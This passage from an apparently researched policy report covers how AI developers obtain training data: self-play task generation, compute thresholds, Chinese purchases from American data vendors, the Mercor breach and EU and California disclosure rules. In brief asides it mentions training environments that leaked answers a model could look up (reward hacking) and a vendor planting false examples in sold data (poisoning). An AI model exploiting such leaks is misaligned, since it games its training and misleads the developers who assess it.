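People still contribute to such data indirectly, because the teacher learned from human work. If a lawyer's memos improved the teacher, it could write thousands of similar memos for the student, and the student's developer would not have to pay a lawyer. But the developer of the best model has no better model to learn from. In a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that a model weaker than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, can learn from tasks that K3 writes, but that a leading model cannot reliably write tasks to improve itself. Distillation can therefore replace expert work much more easily for developers behind the frontier than for the leader.

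### Problems that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn without demonstrations if a program can check its answers. This is how DeepSeek-R1-Zero made the large gain in competition mathematics described earlier. People supplied the problems and correct answers, and the model wrote the reasoning it learned from, which is why Foody calls this kind of training "a bet on synthetic data."

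Researchers have since tried to have models write the problems too. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the usual method, called self-play. A proposer model looks at past tasks or a known theorem and writes a new task, and a solver, which may be the same model, attempts it several times. A computer then runs the solver's code or checks its proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. The solver earns a reward for each correct attempt. A common reward for the proposer is

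reward = 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed

The formula applies only to tasks that the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. A task the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.875, and a task it gets right seven times earns 0.125. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder tasks. Purchased tasks do not get harder as the model improves. One person told Barber and Denain that a developer might discard a task once a model passes it about 70 percent of the time.

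Difficult tasks aren't always useful for training. Multiplying two enormous numbers is hard for a language model, but practicing it would teach the model little about accounting. Some versions of self-play therefore also use a judge's score to weight the proposer's reward. The founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Automatic checks can also miss part of what makes work good. A researcher pointed out to Barber and Denain that many programs may pass the same tests even though some are much better designed.

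People still choose the subject and build the checker. In mathematics and programming, they can then use the same checker for millions of problems, so each new problem needs very little human work.

### Tasks inside simulated software

Office tasks are harder to generate because a model may not know at the start what the software allows. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having the proposer carry out each task before setting it. One of their three test environments was AppWorld, a collection of imitation apps for jobs such as sending payments and keeping to-do lists.

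The proposer explores the apps, chooses a goal and achieves it. It might find a restaurant bill in a user's messages, divide it among three friends in an expense app and add a reminder to a to-do list. The system saves the state of the apps whenever the proposer reports finishing part of the job, and again at the end. It then resets the apps and gives the solver only the written task. The solver gets full marks if it leaves the apps in the same final state, and otherwise gets partial credit for each earlier saved state it reached.

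Partial credit matters when tasks are hard. A solver that succeeds 2 percent of the time has a 72 percent chance of failing all 16 of its attempts. Without partial credit, those attempts would all score zero, and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. In AppWorld, partial credit reduced the share of attempts with no reward from 39 percent to about 22 percent by the end of training.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with reinforcement learning on the human-written tasks that came with each environment. They used a 4-billion-parameter model for the first two environments and a 30-billion-parameter model for AppWorld. The figures are the percentages of test tasks the models completed.

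| Training | ALFWorld (household chores) | ScienceWorld (simple science) | AppWorld (apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| Tasks written by the model | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Tasks written by people | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Model's tasks, then people's | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

The model's own tasks produced 84 to 92 percent of the improvement that human-written tasks did. This comparison may slightly understate the value of the model's tasks, because the human-written training tasks came from the same benchmarks as the test. The combined training did best in all three environments, though some of its advantage may have come from its extra 200 steps of self-play.

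Exploration was essential. When the proposer wrote tasks without trying them and the solver's most common result counted as the correct answer, the AppWorld score reached only 29.5 percent.

People had still built the apps, filled them with realistic users and decided what actions were possible. Models can do some of this too. Kimi K2's developer used models to generate whole environments. Liu and colleagues describe two other systems, GenEnv and SPADE, that create environments and adjust their difficulty to the solver, the model that attempts the tasks. SPADE compares the solver's results with and without a secret hint. A large gap suggests that the task is possible but the solver has not yet learned to do it.

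This method would not work as well for the contract lawyer's memo. A simulated law office could record whether the model sent a notice to the supplier, but the record would not show whether sending one was good advice. If the proposer misread the contract, its saved result would be wrong, and the solver would earn full marks for making the same mistake.

### Learning more from each example

Developers would also need less human-made data if their models learned as efficiently as people. DePue estimates that a person can learn a subject from one textbook, while a language model might need the equivalent of hundreds. He thinks researchers may find much more efficient methods but calls fundamental progress slow and unpredictable.

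*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses new figures from OpenAI to examine how well 13 of the company's models predict a fixed sample of its own code. The models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. More efficient learning could explain this change in pre-training, but so could larger training runs or more training text that resembles OpenAI's code. Separating these causes would require knowing how much compute and what data went into each model.

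### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data will limit AI however much of it developers collect, because it cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. They think AI systems should learn mainly by acting over long periods and observing the results.

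Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton think the same approach can work outside mathematics if systems learn from measurable effects. A fitness assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. They also argue that a system trained on experts' opinions cannot discover strategies that those experts fail to appreciate.

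The case for training models on the outcomes of their actions is strong because this avoids the main weakness of machine-written text, that a model may simply repeat what it has already learned. A failed proof or a user's worse night's sleep can show that the model was wrong. Users still choose the goals and report whether they are satisfied.

DePue's point that efficient learning cannot supply information nobody recorded applies here too, though he does not discuss their essay. A law firm may know from long experience which suppliers will give in after a stern letter and which will go to court. A model could be trained on every published contract and still lack this information.

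This argument works well against methods that only learn more from existing text, and against self-play in a simulated office, where the suppliers behave as the designers imagined. It is weaker against Silver and Sutton, because a system that worked at the firm for several years could observe how the suppliers behave. One of DePue's readers similarly suggests in a comment that models could learn on the job from a company's private data, with none of it going back to the developer. The firm's knowledge would then improve its copy of the model without any data vendor or lawyer writing it down.

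Learning from experience is slow and expensive in such work, however. A contract dispute can last for years, and its outcome depends partly on luck and the other side's lawyers. Few clients would risk lawsuits so that a half-trained model could learn from ending contracts improperly. Until simulations can accurately predict such outcomes, a lawyer's judgment will often be the cheaper source of feedback.

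### Work that a program cannot check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. They had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

Tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, bear more directly on training data. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In the first, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models would have to do similar work well to replace the experts, since designing a test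 is much like writing a training task and scoring an argument is much like grading a memo. But METR's researchers may have wanted more originality than a developer needs from an ordinary training task.

Foody describes a similar limit in Mercor's legal environments. Lawyers outline a realistic case and list the emails and files it should contain, and models help to write them. The lawyers then write the tasks and scoring guides, using an AI assistant to help examine a model's attempts. Foody says that when a leading model writes a guide to its own mistakes, it may get half of the statements right and half wrong, which makes the guide useless for training. He gives the proportion only as an illustration, and he has an interest in this conclusion because he sells expert work. But his conclusion fits METR's results and the finding mentioned earlier that model-written guides were much less accurate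 than human ones.

He accepts several exceptions, including mathematics, some programming and some cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, one AI agent can attack a system while another defends it, so people are needed more to design realistic systems than to grade the results.

Better AI judges could add to these exceptions. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited part of their success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a "universal verifier". *Explorer-Zero* mentions J-Zero, a system for open-ended tasks that trains a judge together with the proposer and solver. But a judge that shares the solver's mistakes will reward them, so developers would still want experts to check its judgments.

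### What Mercor spends on running models

Mercor itself now relies heavily on models. The company says it spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. This doesn't show that it spends more on models than on experts, because salaries presumably exclude its contractors, who earn about $1.5 billion a year at the daily rate given earlier.

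Mercor's use of experts has also kept growing. Foody says they worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, and that growth was accelerating. So far, models seem to have made each expert more productive without reducing the demand for experts. The use of models also makes "human-made" a looser description of what Mercor sells, because a lawyer may have written the scoring guide for a case while a model wrote most of its emails.

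### The effect on compute thresholds

The effect on a compute threshold depends on who generates the data. In the earlier example, a developer with a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP paid $100 million for 100,000 training tasks. Suppose its own model writes the tasks instead, producing two for every one kept and making 16 test attempts at each. If each written task and each attempt takes 500,000 tokens, every finished task requires 17 million tokens. To generate each token, the model uses 100 billion parameters and performs 2 operations per parameter.

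| Source of the 100,000 tasks | Compute to make them (FLOP) | Compute to train on them (FLOP) | New total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | None | 2.6 × 10^24 | 1.16 × 10^25 |
| The developer's own model | 3.4 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 1.19 × 10^25 |

At $15 per million tokens, the price Mechanize used, each task would cost about $255 to make instead of $1,000 to buy. The developer would be paying for computation instead of expert work. If the law counts that computation, as the European rules do, the total includes more of what made the model capable, so the threshold should track capability better, although the total still would not measure the tasks' quality.

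The same logic applies to a model's own attempts, which are also machine-made data. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. That pace could not last long once reasoning training made up a large share of total compute, but the growth moved more of the learning into a stage whose compute regulators can count.

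If the data comes from another company's model, most of the relevant compute counts toward that company's total. Suppose the developer instead buys 500 billion tokens of text from a rival's model that uses 200 billion parameters per token. Generating the text takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP and training on it takes 3 × 10^23, so the developer's total rises only to 9.5 × 10^24, still below the European threshold. The rival may have used 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train its model, but none of that counts toward the developer's total. The developer may not know the size of the rival's model, in which case it can only estimate the compute used to generate the text. Regulators would have had a chance to examine the rival's model, but the developer's model might not have the same safeguards.

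More efficient learning would also weaken a fixed threshold. Self-play replaces human work with computation, but a model that needed one textbook instead of a hundred could use less of both. Lawmakers could lower the threshold if every developer had the method. But if only one had it, its model could reach the frontier with far less compute than its rivals needed, and would fall below a threshold suited to them.

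Whether machine-made data can replace human work may depend on the field. Hacking is one of the easier dangerous abilities to train with machine-made tasks, so a developer that improved it through self-play would add to its compute count. Laboratory biology is harder, because a program cannot check most experiments and running them in a laboratory takes weeks. To improve a model's laboratory judgment, a developer might still have to pay biologists for demonstrations, which would barely change the count.

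## Sales of training data to Chinese developers and proposals to restrict them

Chinese developers are the closest real example of developers short of chips, which gives them more reason than most to buy good data. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but American vendors are allowed to sell Chinese developers almost any training data that is not about real people. If expert data could make up for a shortage of chips, these developers should be able to match American models with much less computing power, and a compute threshold might miss their best models.

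### What Chinese developers buy

Forbes reported on August 5, 2026, that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors. Forbes got the figure from two data entrepreneurs, who relied on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to Roko's Basilisk's newsletter article *The $500M Side Door*. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the figure covers data labeling in general, with no separate amount for training environments.

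In November, the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk named nine vendors in connection with Chinese developers, though its evidence varied by company. The table covers the four already in the news in August. According to *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026), none of the four answered the New York Post's questions.

| Vendor | Reported business with Chinese developers | Response |
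|---|---|---|
| Mercor | About 2% of second-quarter revenue; software-engineering environments for Alibaba | Declined to comment to Forbes in August; confirmed Chinese clients in December |
| AfterQuery | At least $50 million in recurring revenue | Told Forbes it does not disclose customers |
| Surge AI | Its chief executive traveled to China to meet developers | Told Forbes it does not disclose customers |
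| Turing | Some work, amount not reported | None reported |

Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's chief executive now says Chinese customers account for less than 1 percent of revenue and denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. He was answering criticism from the founders of two rivals, Micro1 and Scale AI. Scale had walked away from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds. Osawa reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, so it seems to want more Chinese customers.

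The figures for individual vendors add up to only a small part of the $500 million. Two percent of Mercor's revenue is $40 million at its June rate of $2 billion a year, and AfterQuery adds at least $50 million. Surge, Turing and smaller firms would have to account for the remaining $400 million or so. That is possible, but Surge's total revenue was about $1 billion to $1.2 billion, and Kourabi and Patel say such vendors earn most of their money from Western developers.

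Even if the estimate is right, it comes to an average of $83 million per developer, while OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025. Chinese developers therefore probably have less purchased data as well as fewer chips, and either shortage could explain why their models trail American ones. Still, $83 million would buy more than 40,000 tasks at $2,000 each, about twenty times as many as Mercor used to improve a Qwen model.

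Many of the purchases seem to be ready-made datasets. Roko's Basilisk explains that vendors develop their methods on custom projects for companies such as OpenAI, then use those methods to make a standard package for several buyers. The package includes scoring guides and a selection of problems worth practicing, so a Chinese developer that buys it can skip months of trial and error.

### Whether the purchases improved Chinese models

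Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that they believe Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to training environments "played a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. They give no sales figures or test results to support this. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, published in Lawfare, a legal site, Dagher (2026) repeats the claim but omits "we believe", which makes it sound better established than it is.

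The claim is plausible, since Surge's own Corecraft experiment showed that its environments can improve GLM 4.6. But Surge used a model that Z.ai had already released, and the experiment does not show that Z.ai bought anything.

Chinese developers also have other sources of training tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Moonshot had AI models generate whole environments for Kimi K2. *The data industry is still immature* reports that Chinese developers find outside data relatively poor in quality and usually prefer to build their own, and that in-house annotation teams help with this at ByteDance and Alibaba.

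Dagher cites a similar observation by the researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese developers and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. Dagher takes this as a sign that the Chinese developers need American vendors. It could equally mean that they have learned to do without vendors, in which case a ban on sales would hurt them less.

### What Kimi K3 shows

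Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, alarmed Washington in the summer of 2026 because it came close to matching the best American models. Dagher cites K3 to argue for stopping data sales, but his evidence of data purchases is about an older model, K2 Thinking. K3's performance has at least three other possible explanations.

Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* notes that Anthropic has accused Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek of distilling its Claude models on a massive scale. ByteDance offers a rough comparison because its founder reportedly banned distillation in 2023. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) says that smaller Chinese developers have since overtaken ByteDance's best models. ByteDance probably buys expert data too, since its executives helped to estimate the size of the market for it. If so, the data was not enough to keep ByteDance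 ahead, though these companies differ in many other ways.

A ban on data sales would not stop distillation, which passes on some of the value of human-made data. The ban might encourage more distillation. Dagher himself cites a finding by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that Chinese developers copy the outputs of American models partly because their own data industry is immature.

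Moonshot may also have had more computing power than the export rules suggest. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that after K3's release an American agency began mapping how Chinese firms legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, is that Chinese developers rarely use domestic chips to pre-train large models, so they probably still depend on foreign ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), Reuters reported in November, citing three unnamed people, that Chinese companies were trying to secure more capacity abroad before the rules tightened.

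Better algorithms reduce the compute that later developers need. At the rates of improvement that Barnett cites, a developer that matched the frontier six months late would need only 13 to 58 percent of the leader's compute, even with the same data.

K3 would be strong evidence against compute thresholds only if Moonshot had trained it with compute below the thresholds and had caught up because of purchased data. Dagher gives no figure for K3's training compute. Only Moonshot could test the effect of the data, by training the same model without it.

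### The Mercor breach

Developers can also get training data without the vendor's consent. On March 30, 2026, a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. Kannegieter says the data allegedly consisted of contractors' profiles and personal information, video interviews, source code and other company secrets. The hackers allegedly offered the data for $1 million to any number of buyers, at a time when Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day.

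The reported size and contents of the stolen data come from the hackers' claims. Kannegieter writes that it is unclear how much of it was training data or information about developers' methods and how much concerned the contractors. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared that the hackers had obtained secrets about how developers build their models, and 茄子 wrote in July that the pause was still in force. Contractors have filed class-action lawsuits over the breach, according to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about the data industry.

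Kannegieter expects Chinese developers to try to get the data but offers no evidence that any has. A developer that bought a copy would record spending of at most $1 million on data that might have cost many times as much to produce. A developer-based trigger that counted research spending would therefore understate what the developer had gained, and a compute threshold would mostly miss the purchase too.

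Customers may not punish vendors enough to make them improve their security. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor was seeking to double its valuation only months after losing Meta's work. Kannegieter proposes that the federal government help protect important data vendors, as the National Security Agency already does for military contractors.

He also argues that access to compute matters more than data, because data cannot keep a leading developer ahead for long if rivals can steal expert data or distill the models trained on it. This argument supports compute thresholds as well as export controls on chips, but it depends on the stolen data staying useful. Developers regularly order new tasks because their models outgrow the old ones, so the tasks a rival steals might be a year older than those the leader is training on.

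### Why American law allows the sales

The United States already restricts some data sales to China. In February 2024 President Biden signed Executive Order 14117 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreign parties after declaring a national emergency. The order led the Justice Department to write a bulk data rule, completed by April 2025, that bars data brokers from selling large collections of Americans' location records or genomes to Chinese companies. Violators face civil or criminal penalties.

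The rule protects personal data, so a vendor could not sell a Chinese developer the genomes of 100,000 real patients. Section 202.249 excludes "data that does not relate to an individual", even if it is a trade secret. The contract lawyer's memo from the earlier example is about an invented manufacturer and supplier, so the exclusion covers it, along with her scoring guide and most simulated offices. A vendor could sell a Chinese developer 100,000 such tasks without breaking the rule.

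Dagher proposes a new executive order and a new rule following the same approach. The Justice Department would define a category of "covered AI development services", which could include training environments and experts' written reasoning. It would also list Chinese developers to which nobody could sell these services. Before selling to anyone else, a vendor would have to find out who owned the customer and what the customer would train with the data. A vendor that ignored obvious warning signs would be liable.

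He thinks such checks would be practical because vendors have only a handful of well-known customers, whereas an AI company may serve millions of people. According to one industry count he cites, four American vendors have more than 75 percent of the market. They also employ tens of thousands of contractors, any of whom could report a violation, and under existing law whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties, paid from a $300 million fund.

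Dagher adds that vendors now use AI models to help make their data, so even where China could reproduce the data, Chinese developers would have to use their own scarce compute and labor. The effect on their compute would probably be modest, because in the earlier example, generating 100,000 tasks with a model took about an eighth as much compute as training on them.

### Problems with a sales ban

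One objection to restricting sales of training data is that the data is easy to copy. Dagher replies that people smuggle chips too, and that raising China's costs is better than doing nothing. But a smuggled chip can serve only one training run at a time, while one leaked dataset could supply every developer in China. His argument is stronger for restricting continuing services, in which a vendor studies a model's weaknesses and makes new tasks for it, because a copy of earlier tasks cannot replace the next round of work.

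Customer checks would be better at establishing who owns a customer than how it uses the data. One founder told Barber and Denain that even vendors with legitimate customers often don't know how those customers use their data. A Chinese developer could also avoid American vendors by hiring experts directly. To prevent that, Congress or the Justice Department would have to decide which kinds of professional advice Americans may sell abroad, and many of the experts live in other countries anyway.

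The First Amendment limits what the government can ban because it protects writing, including legal memos. The Berman Amendment also stops a president from using the emergency powers act to regulate "informational materials" directly. Dagher tries to avoid both problems by regulating custom work as a service and excluding datasets that anyone can obtain.

This solution leaves a gap for the ready-made packages that Chinese developers seem to favor. Vendors sell these packages privately to a few customers, so they are not public, but they are not made to a Chinese buyer's specifications either. Vendors could keep selling them if the rule covered only custom work, and if it covered the packages too, a vendor could argue in court that it was selling information, much as a publisher does.

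A ban would also cost American vendors money. By the figures above, Chinese customers provide about 7 to 10 percent of the industry's revenue, but their share varies widely between vendors. The loss would barely affect Mercor, while AfterQuery would lose at least $50 million a year. Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that restrictions would also hurt American open-source AI, because only the two or three richest developers could afford to build their own networks of experts. His argument holds if vendors need Chinese orders to keep serving smaller American customers, which seems unlikely for Mercor but possible for some of its competitors.

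### Government contracts and foreign investors

Representative Michael McCaul wants vendors to choose between working for the American government and working for Chinese developers. He told the New York Post that a company with federal contracts "should not also be helping a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company build better AI". Surge has listed the US Army and Air Force as customers, and Mercor told its staff in July that it had won a federal contract. McCaul's approach would avoid most of the free speech problem, but a vendor could keep its Chinese customers by giving up government work.

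Another concern is that a foreign competitor could invest in a vendor. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that vendors often know which abilities a developer is trying to improve and how. An investor might gain access to those plans or to valuable datasets. Kourabi and Patel say that several American developers stopped buying from Scale after Meta invested in it because they did not want Meta to see what data they were ordering.

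Hovde recommends requiring foreign investors in American data vendors to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews such deals for security risks. Requiring this for every deal would mean changing the rules, but she thinks new guidance might be enough for vendors whose data trains models in sensitive abilities. Officials could then spot a pattern across many small investments that each looked harmless. She also worries that a vendor controlled by a foreign rival could plant false examples in data it sells to American developers.

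Investment review would not stop ordinary sales. Hovde says much of this trade falls outside the authority of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, though some datasets may contain technical knowledge the bureau already controls. She suggests that officials first get to know the vendors and their overseas operations, since several American companies run labeling businesses in China for Chinese customers.

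### China's vendors and its own export limits

Restrictions would matter less if Chinese vendors could replace American ones. 硅星人Pro reports that UniPat, a Chinese vendor less than a year old, was negotiating in September to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, reportedly from investors including Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese developers pay roughly $150 to $450 for a record of a user's actions and about $1,500 for a complete recording of a work task. American developers pay similar prices for training tasks.

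Chinese developers also have problems with data quality. They have begun testing whether purchased data improves their models, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was poor. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the training environments Xiaomi released with one model had leaks in their records of code changes, where a model could look for the answer. American vendors' experience with such faults may be harder for Chinese firms to copy than any particular dataset.

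*Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, argues that American restrictions only encourage China to develop its own technology. The Chinese government is considering restrictions too. Dagher writes that its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) about limiting transfers of their key training data abroad, which he takes as a sign that training data is strategically important. But officials may also want something to bargain with, and talks about a possible rule don't show how much the data improves a model. American developers buy most of their expert work at home, so they might lose little beyond the cheap labeling and Chinese-language data that Global Times describes as Chinese companies' strengths.

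## What disclosure laws reveal about training data

The European Union and California already require developers to publicly describe their training data, and both apply these rules to many models below the compute thresholds. The expert-rich developer in the earlier example, whose model took only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, is not subject to Europe's strictest rules but must still publish a summary of its training data. A reader would probably learn from the summary that the developer had paid people to make data, but not that it spent $700 million a year on it.

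### The European summary

Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The developer must cover every stage of training, post the completed form on its website by the release date, and update it if further training changes the answers. For models released before August 2, 2025, the deadline is August 2, 2027. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

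The form requires much more detail about some kinds of data than others.

| Source of data | What the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Websites it crawled | The crawler's name, the dates, the kinds of content, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content |
| Large public datasets | Names and links |
| Licensed archives | Whether it has licenses, and for which media |
| Other private datasets from third parties | A general description, with names only if they are already public |
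| Users | Whether it trained on their data, and from which products |
| AI models | The names of models on the market that generated training data, and some information about others |
| Commissioned human work | A description in the developer's own words |

These differences follow from the law's main purpose, which is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. A newspaper needs to know whether a developer copied its website. The Commission wants little detail about licensed archives because their owners signed the contracts and already know about the use. The contract lawyer from the earlier example has also been paid, so she has no obvious claim to enforce. The Commission hopes the summaries will serve privacy, research and competition too, but it does not aim to use them to estimate a model's capability. The form's section on removing illegal content leaves out data choices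 made "to increase the capability of the model".

The only required measure of size is a broad range for each medium. The form has three ranges for text, divided at 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, points out that SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, is in the same top range as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

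The form is more useful for tracing distillation. European rules don't count the compute used to train a teacher model toward the student's total, but the student's developer has to name the teacher if the teacher is on the market. A regulator could then identify the larger model that a small one was distilled from.

### The confidential file

Developers must also keep technical documentation and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Annex XI of the AI Act, the documentation must include the training compute, the number of data points, the data's origin and main characteristics, and how the developer obtained and selected the data. Officials must protect trade secrets in these files. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

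The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, includes a standard form for this documentation. Developers use it to describe, among other things, the methods and resources they used to annotate data. "Resources" could cover the number of experts or the hours they worked, but a developer could also answer without a figure. The number of data points has the same weakness as a token count, since a single total would count a lawyer's tasks together with billions of web pages.

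The AI Office can request more information to check whether a developer is complying with the Act. It could therefore ask how many tasks lawyers had written for a model, but it would first have to know that this was worth asking.

### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, a developer must post documentation about its training data before it makes a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, publicly available to Californians. The law covers releases since 2022, free or paid, and applies to developers of any size. The fine-tuning team from the earlier example would have to post a disclosure if it released its model to the public. It would not have to do so in Europe, because it added too little compute to count as the model's provider.

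*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, explains that developers must cover twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and when it collected and first used the data. As written, these requirements cover a purchase of expert tasks better than the European form does.

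The answers can be vague, because the law requires only a "high-level summary" and allows general ranges for the number of data points. The law firm ECJ notes that this wording replaced a stricter requirement to describe each dataset. Legislators recognized that detailed answers might let competitors work out what data a model used. ECJ also doubts whether a list of sources would satisfy the law without identifying who supplied which dataset.

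Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law has no trade-secret provision and no compliance mechanism of its own. A legislative analysis cited by Popular AI identifies the likely route for enforcement as the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

### One purchase on two forms

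Suppose a developer commissions 100,000 training tasks from a vendor. Lawyers write 60,000 at $1,000 each. Biologists write the other 40,000, and the developer pays $4,000 for each of these because it wants exclusive rights. The purchase costs $220 million. If each task and its scoring guide total 5,000 tokens, the purchase adds 500 million tokens to the 15 trillion the developer already has, or about 0.003 percent.

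A developer that wrote as generally as its real counterparts do might complete the two disclosures like this:

| Item | EU form | California disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | Trillions of tokens |
| Source | Our vendors and experienced professionals | Third parties and human trainers |
| Kind of data | Tasks representing professional work | Text, including prompts and grading criteria |
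| Purpose | To improve help with such tasks | To improve help with professional work |
| Bought or licensed? | No such question for commissioned work | Yes, some datasets |
| Dates | Latest data collected in June 2026 | Collection began in 2018 and continues |

A reader would learn that professionals made some of the data. The next table shows which of the more important facts about the purchase each rule, including Annex XI, would reveal.

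| Fact about the purchase | EU public form | California disclosure | EU confidential file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume: 100,000 tasks | No | Only if the developer counts them separately | Only if it counts them separately or officials ask |
| Cost: $220 million | No | No | No, unless officials ask |
| Field: law and biology | Only if the developer volunteers it | Only if the developer volunteers it | Probably in broad terms |
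| Authorship: lawyers and biologists hired by a vendor | That people made data, but not who | Perhaps the vendor's name | Probably how the developer obtained the data |
| Exclusivity: biology tasks only | No | No | No, unless officials ask |

The most serious omission is the field the tasks cover. A regulator worried about biological weapons would want to know that a developer had 40,000 exclusive biology tasks, whatever they cost, but the developer could meet the wording of both public rules without using the word "biology".

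In Europe, two developers could also report the same tasks under different headings. Commissioned tasks belong under "other sources of data". Tasks bought from a vendor's catalogue look more like a private dataset from a third party. If AI models wrote most of the material and experts only corrected it, the developer could report it as synthetic data. An outsider who added up the answers under any one heading would miss some of the expert work.

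### What developers have published

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five completed copies of the European form in an exhaustive search that ended on January 12, 2026. Enforcement began on August 2, and five days later the AI Accountability Lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, reported 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab gave most of them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the form requires this.

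Even a high grade would reveal little about expert data. Blankvoort and colleagues score a form on 242 points, of which only 28 concern machine-made data and "other sources" combined.

The lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. It found none from Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 prompted calls to stop American data sales. Outsiders have so far learned nothing from the European rule about how much expert data developers bought in the cases where they most want to know.

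OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has two sentences on commissioned work. OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, and that it "worked with experienced professionals" on data representing real knowledge work. The same two sentences appear in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), so readers couldn't tell from the summaries if OpenAI had doubled its purchases between the two models or stopped them altogether.

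Other answers on these forms are puzzling. OpenAI says its web crawling for GPT-6 Astra started in about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, and doesn't explain the date. Its form for GPT-5.5 is marked as the first version and dated July 29, 2026, about three months after the model's release and four days before enforcement began.

Anthropic's form for Claude Opus 5 lists only "acquired physical texts" under other sources. Elsewhere on the form, Anthropic mentions preference data used in reinforcement learning and private third-party datasets that cover "diverse domains and content types". It may have counted its purchases from data vendors among those third-party datasets. Anthropic also reports that it may train on data from its employees' use of unreleased models, a source that would not appear in any record of data purchases.

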